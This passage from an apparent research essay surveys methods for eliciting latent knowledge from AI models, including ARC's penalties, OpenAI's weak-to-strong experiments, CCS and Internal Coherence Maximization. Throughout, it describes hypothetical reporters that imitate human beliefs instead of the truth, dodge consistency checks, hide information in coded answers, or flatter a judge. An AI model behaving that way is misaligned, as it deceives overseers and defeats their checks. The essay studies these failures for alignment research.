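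In a weak-to-strong version, the weak model could take a working program, insert a bug and label the result as broken. The student would see only the altered program. The label would be correct even if the weak model could not have found the bug by reading the code, so a student that copied the weak model's usual judgments would have a higher training loss.

To test ARC's counterexample, the experimenter would then use bugs that the weak model could neither invent nor understand, but that the strong model can detect after training on correct labels. A simulator limited to the weak model's ideas would miss these bugs, so if the student caught them, that would be good evidence that operator labels can elicit more than the operator knows, at least for bugs in code.

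### Imitative generalization

ARC's most ambitious data strategy, imitative generalization, uses machine learning to search for a better way for people to understand the world:

1. Define the changes that people could make to their model of the world.
2. Train an AI to predict what forecasts people would make after adopting any given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the most accurate forecasts.
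4. Have people adopt it, operate the vault with their new understanding, and label the results.

This method avoids the earlier worry that science is too slow, because it can search directly for knowledge that improves predictions. If it works, people can label scenes that a reporter limited to ordinary human science would get wrong.

The counterexample is an ontology mismatch. The best-predicting model might use only unfamiliar quantities, none of which corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People could use it to forecast the footage but would not know how to label whether the diamond was still there. Christiano and colleagues thought people might still work out the connection between these quantities and familiar objects by studying the new model, perhaps much faster than they could have discovered it through science. But they had no general way to tell whether a proposed connection was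 correct.

An experimenter could try a modest version by searching for written notes that help a weak model predict measurements, then having the weak model use them to label examples for a strong student. Notes in ordinary language would probably keep the familiar concepts, so success would not answer the counterexample. A harder test would allow notes in a code that the weak model can use for prediction but has never connected to ordinary objects.

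ARC concluded that none of its data strategies was enough on its own in the worst case, and that training would also have to favor the direct translator, for example by penalizing bad reporters.

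## Methods that change what the student is rewarded for learning

ARC's other approach was to leave the data alone and add a regularizer to the training objective, so that developers minimize

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on answers} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. With flawless labels, even a tiny $\lambda$ favors whichever reporter has the lower penalty. With weak labels, the penalty also has to outweigh the reward for imitation. If $P_{\text{sim}}$ and $P_{\text{true}}$ are the penalties on the simulator and the truthful reporter, and nothing else favors either, the truthful reporter wins only if

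$$N\varepsilon c < \lambda\,(P_{\text{sim}} - P_{\text{true}})$$

This is the earlier inequality, except that the penalty now supplies the head start $B$. Developers can't simply raise $\lambda$ until the inequality holds, because a very strong penalty may also stop the student from learning the task.

Burns and colleagues tried counterparts to several of ARC's penalties, and none clearly helped. The experiments were preliminary and not fully tuned, so they are weak evidence against the methods. The auxiliary confidence loss and extra training on text from the task, neither of which ARC had listed, worked better.

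### Penalizing complexity

ARC's first idea was to penalize complicated reporters. This would favor a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator only needs to find each concept in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, including how all the concepts relate to one another. Developers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, since the translator would then need to find only a few concepts.

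The counterexample is a large ontology mismatch, which can make translation more complicated than simulation. Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while the people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or decay. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. A simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its size grows more slowly, and it is simpler than the translator if the objects are large enough.

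ARC's sample code measures complexity by the sum of the reporter's squared parameters, which is also what standard weight decay penalizes. The OpenAI team had no success with weight decay or dropout. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts fine-tuning to a limited kind of change in each layer, didn't help at any setting the team tried. Averaging the model's parameters over the course of training didn't help either.

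These results give little evidence about whether simplicity would favor a direct translator over a human simulator. Large students were already poor at copying their small supervisors' errors, so a penalty had less imitation to prevent. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that has learned a great deal about people. If the supervisor were human, a small change might be enough to make the student answer as a person would. LoRA would allow that change as readily as one that made the student truthful.

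### Penalizing computation and late variables

A human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer any question, while a direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions. ARC therefore considered penalizing reporters for computing time. But the Game of Life example is a problem for this penalty too, because finding a large pattern requires checking all its cells. In general, translation can take more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating a person may take a fixed amount.

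This counterexample works only if the human's reasoning takes fairly little computation on the training questions. Some inferences, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, take an extremely large amount, but those may be too hard for the translator as well. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset on which translation would be reliably faster, and they considered this strategy more promising than their earlier ones.

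A related penalty depends on which of the predictor's variables the reporter reads. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can read earlier variables, such as those for the diamond itself. The penalty could count both the computation behind the variables the reporter reads and the reporter's own computation, so that the reporter gains nothing by reading the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

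Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, and much later the picture rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, but the simulator needs the complete footage to determine whether a viewer would notice.

The order can also be reversed. In ARC's counterexample, a thief undetectably tampers with the camera and only later decides whether to take the diamond. After the tampering, the predictor can compute what people will believe but not yet what will happen. A reporter can then answer "yes" as soon as it computes *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think it is, which gives it a lower penalty than the translator.

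The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in a contest for new ideas in early 2022. Several of those described in its *ELK prize results* would limit how many of the predictor's activations the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses which to read, much the same counterexample applies, because it may need fewer activations to work out what people will believe than to work out the truth. If developers fix the choice in advance, the translator may be unable to find what it needs. For instance, a predictor might store facts in no predictable order, so the diamond's location is in a different place each time.

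### What the linear probes found

A linear probe is one of the simplest and fastest reporters, since it only takes a weighted sum of activations. If a probe could read the truth from a model's activations but not the supervisor's answers, limiting the reporter to a probe would prevent it from imitating the supervisor.

The OpenAI probes gave little reason to expect this. Even with correct labels, they were ten points less accurate than full fine-tuning, and with weak labels they did worse still. In separate experiments where both supervisor and student were probes, the results were qualitatively similar to those with fine-tuning. The SciQ classifiers described earlier were also probes, and they copied their supervisors' errors closely when the features made that easy, so even a simple reporter can learn to imitate its supervisor.

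The probes trained after weak fine-tuning gave more encouraging results. They reached 78% accuracy, which closed 60% of the gap between ordinary probes and full fine-tuning and was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the naive student's own answers. The student's activations represented the correct answer more clearly than its outputs did. Burns and colleagues compare this with earlier work on biased training data, where a model's outputs were heavily biased but a probe could still read the intended concept from its activations.

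They suggest a two-step method based on this result, in which developers fine-tune on weak labels and then use a simpler, probe-based method to find the right concept. The 78% figure does not test the whole method, because the final probe was trained on correct labels. In ELK, developers would have correct labels only for questions that people can judge, and a probe trained on those labels could still learn what people believe instead of what is true.

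The team read only the model's final activations, which are the least promising ones according to ARC's argument about late variables. Mallen and colleagues' quirky models offer some support for that argument, since probes on the models' middle layers were more reliable than probes on later layers. An experimenter could test the argument more directly by training probes on weak labels at every layer and comparing how many of the supervisor's errors each probe copies.

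### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

ARC proposed penalizing reporters that give plausible answers with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether that predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense with a predictor whose variables meant something else. A human simulator needs only the footage and actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

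Because counting all the possible predictors is impractical, ARC's algorithm searches for the simplest alternative predictor that is consistent with the reporter. If that alternative is much simpler than the real predictor, the reporter evidently isn't using much of the real predictor's latent knowledge, and the algorithm gives it a high penalty.

A human simulator can avoid the penalty on fitting many predictors by checking which predictor it has. If it has the right one, it answers as a person would, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description. In the Game of Life, a predictor with an enormous number of cells still follows only three rules, so one example can defeat the penalties on complexity, computation and fitting many predictors.

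Burns and colleagues did not test an equivalent of this penalty, which is hard to apply to their setup. Models arrange their activations differently, so a probe trained on one model would probably fail on another whether it had learned the truth or the supervisor's errors. A fairer test would give the reporter both the question's text and the student's activations, then replace the activations with those of an unrelated model. A reporter whose answers stayed the same would be relying on the text alone, as a simulator could. But a simulator that also used the student's knowledge of people would change its answers, so it would pass as a translator.

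### Penalizing inconsistency

A human simulator's answers may be believable in each situation but inconsistent across situations. In one of ARC's examples, a plan has a feature that often corrupts the camera, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory. The predictor has learned this, but people consider the feature harmless. Among plans with this feature, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to successful tampering and 1% to a real rescue of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time.

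People who see a safe-looking diamond consider tampering and rescue equally likely, and rarely suppose that both happened. The two reporters therefore give different patterns of answers:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator almost never reports both tampering and safety, although the two are unrelated in the vault. Developers can look for such patterns without knowing what happened in any particular case, and penalize the reporter when its answers show them.

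ARC's counterexample is a reporter that predicts which patterns people will check and adjusts its answers to remove them. To do this, it needs information about where people mispredict the footage. It could get this from a model only slightly better than the human model, and doing so might take far less computation than translating from a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

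One prize-winning proposal would require answers to change gradually. For example, a thief might commit a series of thefts, covering the camera with a fake picture twice as fast each time. On the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames, so viewers no longer see it happen. The simulator's answer suddenly changes from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's stays the same. However, it is hard to measure how close two situations are. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its activations but can change their meaning from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". The translator's answers would then have to change abruptly too.

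OpenAI's consistency experiment was much simpler. The strong student rephrased each question, and an extra loss penalized it for answering the two versions differently. The team found no improvement on the language tasks it tried.

This is unsurprising if the supervisor's errors depend on what a question means. A student that has learned a misconception can give the same wrong answer to both versions without being penalized, as in Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's theory. ARC's checks are more demanding because they compare different situations whose answers constrain one another. An experimenter could build a similar check by having the student compare several objects in pairs and penalizing contradictory rankings, though a student with a coherent misconception would pass that too.

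### The auxiliary confidence loss

The most successful change to the objective in the 2023 experiments was the auxiliary confidence loss. It trains the student partly on the weak labels and partly on its own current answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy and $f(x)$ is the student's probability. The first target is the supervisor's probability $w(x)$. The second, $\hat f_t(x)$, is the student's own answer, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's answer counts.

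Burns and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each batch of training examples so that exactly half the answers rounded to 1. In a batch of 32, the 16 questions with the highest probabilities became "yes" and the others "no". This suited their datasets, which had about equal numbers of each answer. For other datasets, developers would have to estimate the right proportion from the weak labels. The adjustment made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

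The weight $\alpha$ rose steadily from zero over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels had the most influence at the start. It reached 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The two parts of the loss are together equivalent to one cross-entropy loss with the mixed target $(1-\alpha)w(x) + \alpha\hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes", the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5.

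| Weight $\alpha$ | Calculation | Target | Effect on a student at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive training) | 0.3 | 0.3 | Strong push towards "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.65 | Weaker push down, but the target is still "yes" |
| 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 | 0.825 | Slight push further towards "yes" |

At full strength, the loss favours the student's answer over the supervisor's mistaken one. The target passes 0.5 once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.29, which for the largest students happens roughly 8% of the way through training. If the student still leans towards "yes" at that point, the loss starts to favour "yes" too.

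With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap.

The loss did not help in every setting. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive training, and when supervisor and student were close in size, it helped little or did harm. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on correct labels, which suggests that the student's own answers were unreliable there. The balanced threshold is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, so the method doesn't carry over directly to chess moves or long responses.

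Two simpler losses that pushed the student's probabilities away from 0.5 generally did less well in fine-tuning. Another variant set the target by multiplying the supervisor's and student's probabilities. In the example above, "yes" gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and "no" gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the target for "yes" is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. This variant beat naive training on two language tasks but did less well than the main method. Because it needs no threshold, Burns and colleagues thought it might be adapted to tasks where the model writes its answer.

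Later results are more modest. Mallen and Belrose did not find the loss particularly effective, and the students trained with it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* recovered a little under half of the gap.

### Which answers the confidence loss strengthens

The confidence loss does not depend on the correct answer. If the correct answer in the example were "no", the arithmetic would be the same, and the loss would preserve the student's mistake despite the supervisor's correct label. The method therefore relies on the student leaning towards the correct answer wherever the two disagree.

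The loss also doesn't remove the reward for imitation. Take two fully trained students, one truthful and one that copies its supervisor, and suppose that they are equally confident and each says "yes" to half of the questions. The second part of the loss is the same for both, because each agrees with itself. The first part still favors the copy, though with less weight. In the notation used earlier, the truthful student wins only if

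$$(1-\alpha)\,N\varepsilon c < B$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$, the reward for imitation falls to a quarter of its usual size. With enough labels, imitation wins anyway.

The large gains in 2023 therefore probably depended on the students learning the task before they learned the supervisor's errors. By the time they would have started copying those errors, the confidence loss was already strengthening their existing answers. This loss works somewhat like early stopping applied to individual questions.

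This protection disappears if the student learns the supervisor's answers first. In the test where every prompt included the weak label, the average benefit of the loss nearly vanished. A human supervisor's misconceptions may fall between that case and the one where the protection holds. A student pretrained on human text may already lean towards a common misconception, or learn it within a few batches, and the loss would then make the student more confident in it.

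For ELK, the confidence loss would reinforce whichever reporter emerged early in training. If that was the direct translator, the loss could help preserve it despite some labeling errors. If it was the human simulator, the loss would reinforce its answer that the diamond is safe. An experimenter could tell which case applies by pausing training before $\alpha$ becomes large and checking the student's answers where the supervisor is systematically wrong. This check needs correct labels, so it can test the method on tasks with known answers but can't show that it works on questions nobody can answer.

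### Generative fine-tuning

Developers can also give the student a better understanding of the task before it sees any weak labels. Burns and colleagues did this for reward modeling in the extra training step mentioned earlier, which they call generative fine-tuning. The student learned to predict ChatGPT conversations that included both the responses people preferred and those they rejected.

The team wanted to make the relevant concept more salient, meaning easier to find in the model's representation. Earlier work found that a language model trained only to predict online reviews came to represent whether a review was positive. Similarly, predicting many good and bad chatbot responses might help a model represent the difference between them.

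Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, and PGR also improved when the supervisors received the same fine-tuning. Adding early stopping based on correct labels, which isn't a usable method, brought PGR to about 30–40%, similar to the other two kinds of task.

Some of the gain may come from leakage. People or stronger models wrote some of the responses, so the student could learn what good responses look like from the text itself rather than from its supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggested collecting responses only from weaker models, but left that to future work.

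Generative fine-tuning makes the intended answer easier to learn, which increases the head start $B$, but it doesn't penalize imitation. In ELK, it could help or hurt. More training on vault footage would teach the predictor more about tampering, but might also move its concepts further from human ones, and training on people's descriptions of the footage would improve its model of what people believe. We can't tell from the reward-modeling result which effect would be larger, because the correct answer in reward modeling is itself a human preference.

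### Rewarding informative answers

Many of the contest proposals would reward something a human simulator seems unable to provide. One proposal starts with two situations that produce identical footage, though the diamond is safe in the first and stolen in the second. The simulator has to give the same answers in both, while the translator's answers differ. Developers could therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

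A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that determines a series of arbitrary choices. The reporter works out every situation a person would consider possible given the footage, then uses the seed to choose one to describe. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but don't track the predictor's latent knowledge about the diamond.

A weak-to-strong method that simply rewarded disagreement with the supervisor would have the same weakness, because disagreement helps only when something directs it towards the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student copies its answers but reverses a random tenth of them, the student will make seven correct answers wrong for every three errors it fixes, and its accuracy will be 66%.

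The most common prize-winning idea was to reward answers that help a second AI, for example by letting it guess the predictor's activations. Random answers would help it less. But the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. For example, ARC says a reporter could invent events on the far side of the moon and use them as a code. Limiting the wording and requiring consistent answers would make such codes harder to use, but ARC could still imagine cases where one would work.

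Other proposals would penalize a reporter if another model could use the reporter's internal computation to predict human behavior. The Alignment Research Center objects that a simulator could be scrambled enough to hide what it was doing and still be simpler than a direct translator. A weak-to-strong version would penalize students whose activations reveal the supervisor's answers. It would have the additional problem that most of those answers are correct, so the penalty could remove the truth along with the errors. Developers would have to target only the errors, which requires knowing where they are.

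Another group of proposals resembles bootstrapping. Developers would train a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalize large changes from one reporter to the next. If the first reporter were truthful, updating it slightly might be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. The counterexample is a predictor that develops an entirely new way of making predictions alongside its old one. Even if the predictor uses the new method very little at first, translating it may require a large addition to the reporter, and adding a human simulator for that part could be easier. A bootstrapping experiment that uses familiar tasks and models from one family would be unlikely to encounter such a change.

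Training several reporters and keeping those that agree would not solve the problem either. If most of them simulate people, selecting for agreement favors the simulators. Christiano and colleagues instead advise training many reporters with different data and combinations of penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reports tampering. A single direct translator would then be enough to expose a theft. This fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for being different, because that reporter's warnings would no longer be evidence of tampering.

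Weak-to-strong researchers could test this advice by training students with different regularizers. They could then count how many of the supervisor's systematic errors at least one student flags, and how many false alarms the students raise. Average PGR would be a poor measure of success because an ensemble can be useful even if most of its members imitate the supervisor.

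## Elicitation without labels as evidence against human simulation

The methods discussed so far all start from a supervisor's labels and try to stop the student from copying the errors in them. Label-free elicitation draws a concept out of a pretrained model without using any labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* presents this as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision.

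Without labels there are no labeling errors to copy, so the reward for imitation, $N\varepsilon c$, is zero. But a label-free model that matches or beats one trained on human labels may still be reporting someone's opinion rather than its own knowledge, because pretraining on human text has already taught it a great deal about what people believe. Without labels, something else has to determine whether it reports the truth or an opinion.

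### Contrast-consistent search

A statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a method on this rule called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Its first author was later the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper. The method has three steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no".
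2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" statements, so that the words themselves no longer stand out.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no", by minimizing

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

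The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the team reported the better of the two readings.

Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may not have happened because the answers were wrong. They described ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own work as an empirical approach to the same goal.

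The main objection comes from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), which proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. For example, a probe could track whether a review mentions a dog, giving $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when it does and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every review. The theorem shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may not be able to express it, and training may not find it.

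Experiments showed that training can find such features. When either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS runs perfectly separated the prompts by their final word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

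In a subtler version, worked examples showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt didn't give her answer to the test question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on companies while staying accurate on other topics. The team acknowledges that when the prompt did state Alice's opinion, the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

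Farquhar and colleagues expected the problem to persist in more sophisticated methods. A model can predict internet text better if it represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so more consistency rules may not exclude them, as in ARC's counterexample to consistency checks. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, developers could end up with a human simulator even without using human labels.

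### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, requires that the labels not contradict one another and also that the pretrained model be able to predict each label from the others. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these labels or uses them as worked examples in its prompt.

Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$. The score for mutual predictability is

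$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)$$

To calculate one term, the algorithm puts all the other labeled examples in the pretrained model's prompt and reads off the probability of the remaining label. The total is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognizes.

The consistency term, $I(D)$, counts contradictory pairs of labels. For example, two different answers to a math problem cannot both be correct, and response A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

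$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability against consistency. Trying every possible labeling would take far too long, so ICM searches for a good one:

1. **Start with a few random labels.** Eight examples are usually enough. Repair any contradictions among them.
2. **Pick another example.** The search favors unlabeled examples that have a logical connection to labeled ones, but it can return to a labeled example and correct it.
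3. **Choose its label.** The model gives the label it finds most likely in light of the others.
4. **Repair contradictions.** If the new label conflicts with an old one, compare the consistent options for the pair and take the one with the highest score.
5. **Accept or reject the change.** Accept it if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, accept it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search, so the algorithm becomes less willing to accept a worse score.

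### Four statements

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one of the first two must be true, and exactly one of the last two. The table scores four possible labelings using invented probabilities and $\alpha = 50$, the paper's starting value. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

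| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | $P$ | $I$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | −3.43 | 0 | −171.5 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

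The first labeling matches the model's idea of harmlessness, so it is easy to predict. The second is just as orderly, but it fits the word "harmful" better than "harmless" in the statements. The third follows no single idea. The fourth is the easiest to predict because every label is the same, and with these numbers the penalty for contradictions is too small to keep it from getting the highest score. In practice, maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

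If the four statements instead concerned two popular misconceptions, one labeling could follow the truth and another could follow what most people believe. Neither would contain a contradiction, and a model that represents both patterns could predict the labels in either. Because ICM's score has no term for truth, ICM would choose whichever pattern the model more readily infers from the statements and the wording of the task.

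### Results on four tasks

The researchers tested ICM on four tasks: judging solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), picking the better of two chatbot responses (Alpaca), and identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for the math task and 70 billion for the other three. The table gives accuracy in percent.

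| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with those labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Correct | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | Crowdworkers' | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Blog authors' gender | Correct | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | Not reported |

ICM came within about a point of correct labels on three tasks and beat crowdworkers' labels on the fourth. It also beat commercial chat models trained extensively on human feedback. The blog task is the only one of the four where the models far outperformed people.

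The labels' accuracy does not fully explain these results. When the researchers added random errors to correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, the models did substantially worse with them. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors in ICM's labels also fit that understanding, and could include misconceptions the model learned from human text.

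Starting ICM from eight wrong labels instead of random ones lowered its accuracy only moderately, because the search could correct them later. Removing the consistency rule made ICM only slightly worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca, ICM almost always gave every example the same label.

### The assistant trained without human labels

The team then used ICM to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Production examples can be too long to fit together in one prompt, so they used a variant that splits the data into parts. It fine-tunes the model on all the parts but one, has the model relabel the part left out, and repeats this for every part.

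The pretrained model labeled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". The team trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning on 250,000 episodes of math, coding and instruction-following. For comparison, the team trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model trained on production-quality human labels. A Claude 4 Opus reward model scored both assistants' responses.

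The two assistants had similar average scores. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code, which the researchers attribute to the high quality of the human labels for those subjects. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on the chat tests.

The comparison between the reward models themselves was less favorable to ICM. With 5,000 examples, the ICM reward model for Claude 3.5 Haiku was slightly more accurate than the one trained on human labels, but for the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet it was less accurate on average. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but we would not expect this pattern if human labels were already holding back the stronger model. ICM was clearly better only when human labels were scarce. With Claude 4 Sonnet, training on 5,000 unlabeled examples beat training on 512 human-labeled ones by 6%.

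The assistant experiment provides little evidence about human simulation, because another reward model judged the responses and there was no independent record of which were correct. If that judge had learned to predict human approval, an assistant that told people what they wanted to hear could score well. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also write in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, that ICM gives developers limited control over a model's behavior and still requires a human-written task description or set of principles.

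### Simpler methods and a failed replication

Later work suggests that good performance on the four tasks was easier to elicit than ICM's results implied. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried several simpler methods on the same data in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The simplest method, putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt, recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a plain prompt and one with many correctly labeled examples.

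Random labels contain no information about which answers are correct, so they can only show the model the task's format and subject. Everything else comes from pretraining. A slightly better method had the model label some examples, removed contradictions, and used the results as examples for the next round. It recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

The researchers also found that the TruthfulQA result had benefited from the correct answers. ICM's consistency rule for this dataset grouped the answers to each question by whether they were actually true or false, then required every answer in a group to have the same label. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its country's government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the rule requires them to share a label. A model that knows London is a capital can reject all four without knowing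 anything about the others.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results when they ran the original code with settings that ICM's authors confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. A developer without correct labels would not know when to stop the search. However, one of ICM's authors had replicated the original findings with separate code and a different model.

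The blog task also left less to elicit than it had first seemed. Shrivastava's team got about 75% accuracy from a plain prompt, ten points more than the original paper, and about 78% with many correct labels. They suspect that a stray space at the end of the original prompts lowered the earlier baseline. A model at 75% is still far better than the human annotators, but a plain prompt was enough to elicit most of that advantage.

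ICM's training sets had only about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another ten points, while the simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to near chance. The difference probably arises because a larger set of correct labels teaches the model something new. The team did not test ICM itself at that size. For ELK, performance after training on the larger set would be a poor estimate of what the model already knew, so a label-free method that falls short of it has not necessarily failed at elicitation.

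### What beating the human labels rules out

A model trained without human labels cannot have learned labellers' errors from those labels. If it is also more accurate than human labellers on questions whose answers are independently known, its outputs cannot simply be what those people would say. This is an advance on most weak-to-strong results, which use a small model as the supervisor instead of a person.

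The result doesn't rule out that the model simulates someone better informed. People with the relevant knowledge wrote much of the text that language models learn from, so a model can surpass a crowdworker by answering as an expert would.

| Task | Who would do worse than the ICM model | Who might do as well |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Someone who guesses | Anyone who can check the solution |
| TruthfulQA | Someone with common misconceptions | Someone who has read the corrections |
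| Alpaca | A typical crowdworker, if single labels are noisy | A simulator of the majority's preferences |
| Blog authors' gender | An ordinary reader | Someone who knows how writing differs between the groups, or has seen the blogs |

Alpaca's test answers are majority votes, so a model could beat the crowdworkers' labels without simulating an expert. A model that had learned from pretraining what most people prefer could do so by leaving out individual quirks.

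The blog result is the best evidence of the four, because the correct answers come from the bloggers' own reports about themselves instead of from human judges. But even with a 20-point lead over people, the model could share many of their errors. If we treat the annotators as one labeller with 60% accuracy, the earlier limit on copied errors is 0.2/0.4, so the model could give the same wrong answer as the annotators on up to half of the posts they misjudged. The annotators' answers on the test pairs would be enough to roughly estimate the actual share.

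*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of these methods, leaves the same possibility open. It argues that debate, bootstrapping and ICM all search for answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. In this account, the pretrained model serves as a prior, a starting estimate of which patterns of behavior are plausible, and this prevents overfitting. The paper justifies this prior by arguing that a pretrained model is the best practical approximation to the process that generated the data.

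That argument favors truth only where true answers are more likely than false ones under the model. Human text contains both accurate science and widespread mistakes, and either can form a coherent pattern. On a subject that nobody understands, the most coherent set of answers might be a popular theory. The model might have learned from its other training that the theory is wrong, but the search for coherence doesn't require it to use that knowledge.

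### Concepts that are less salient than others

ICM can only find concepts that are salient to the model. "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. The sun poem always counted as better, but the model was told only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the task pointed to this preference.

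The poem test covers the case where the intended concept is missing from the task. The more important case for ELK is one where the truth is available but something else is more prominent. Canavan and colleagues tested this with the planted features described earlier and with natural data. In place of ICM, which takes a lot of compute, they used the method of repeatedly reusing the model's own labels, along with CCS and several other probes.

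In the math problems, a professor's opinion reduced accuracy more than any other character's. When the writer admitted to being unsure but said that the professor gave a particular answer, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. The extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and the change of tense by less than two.

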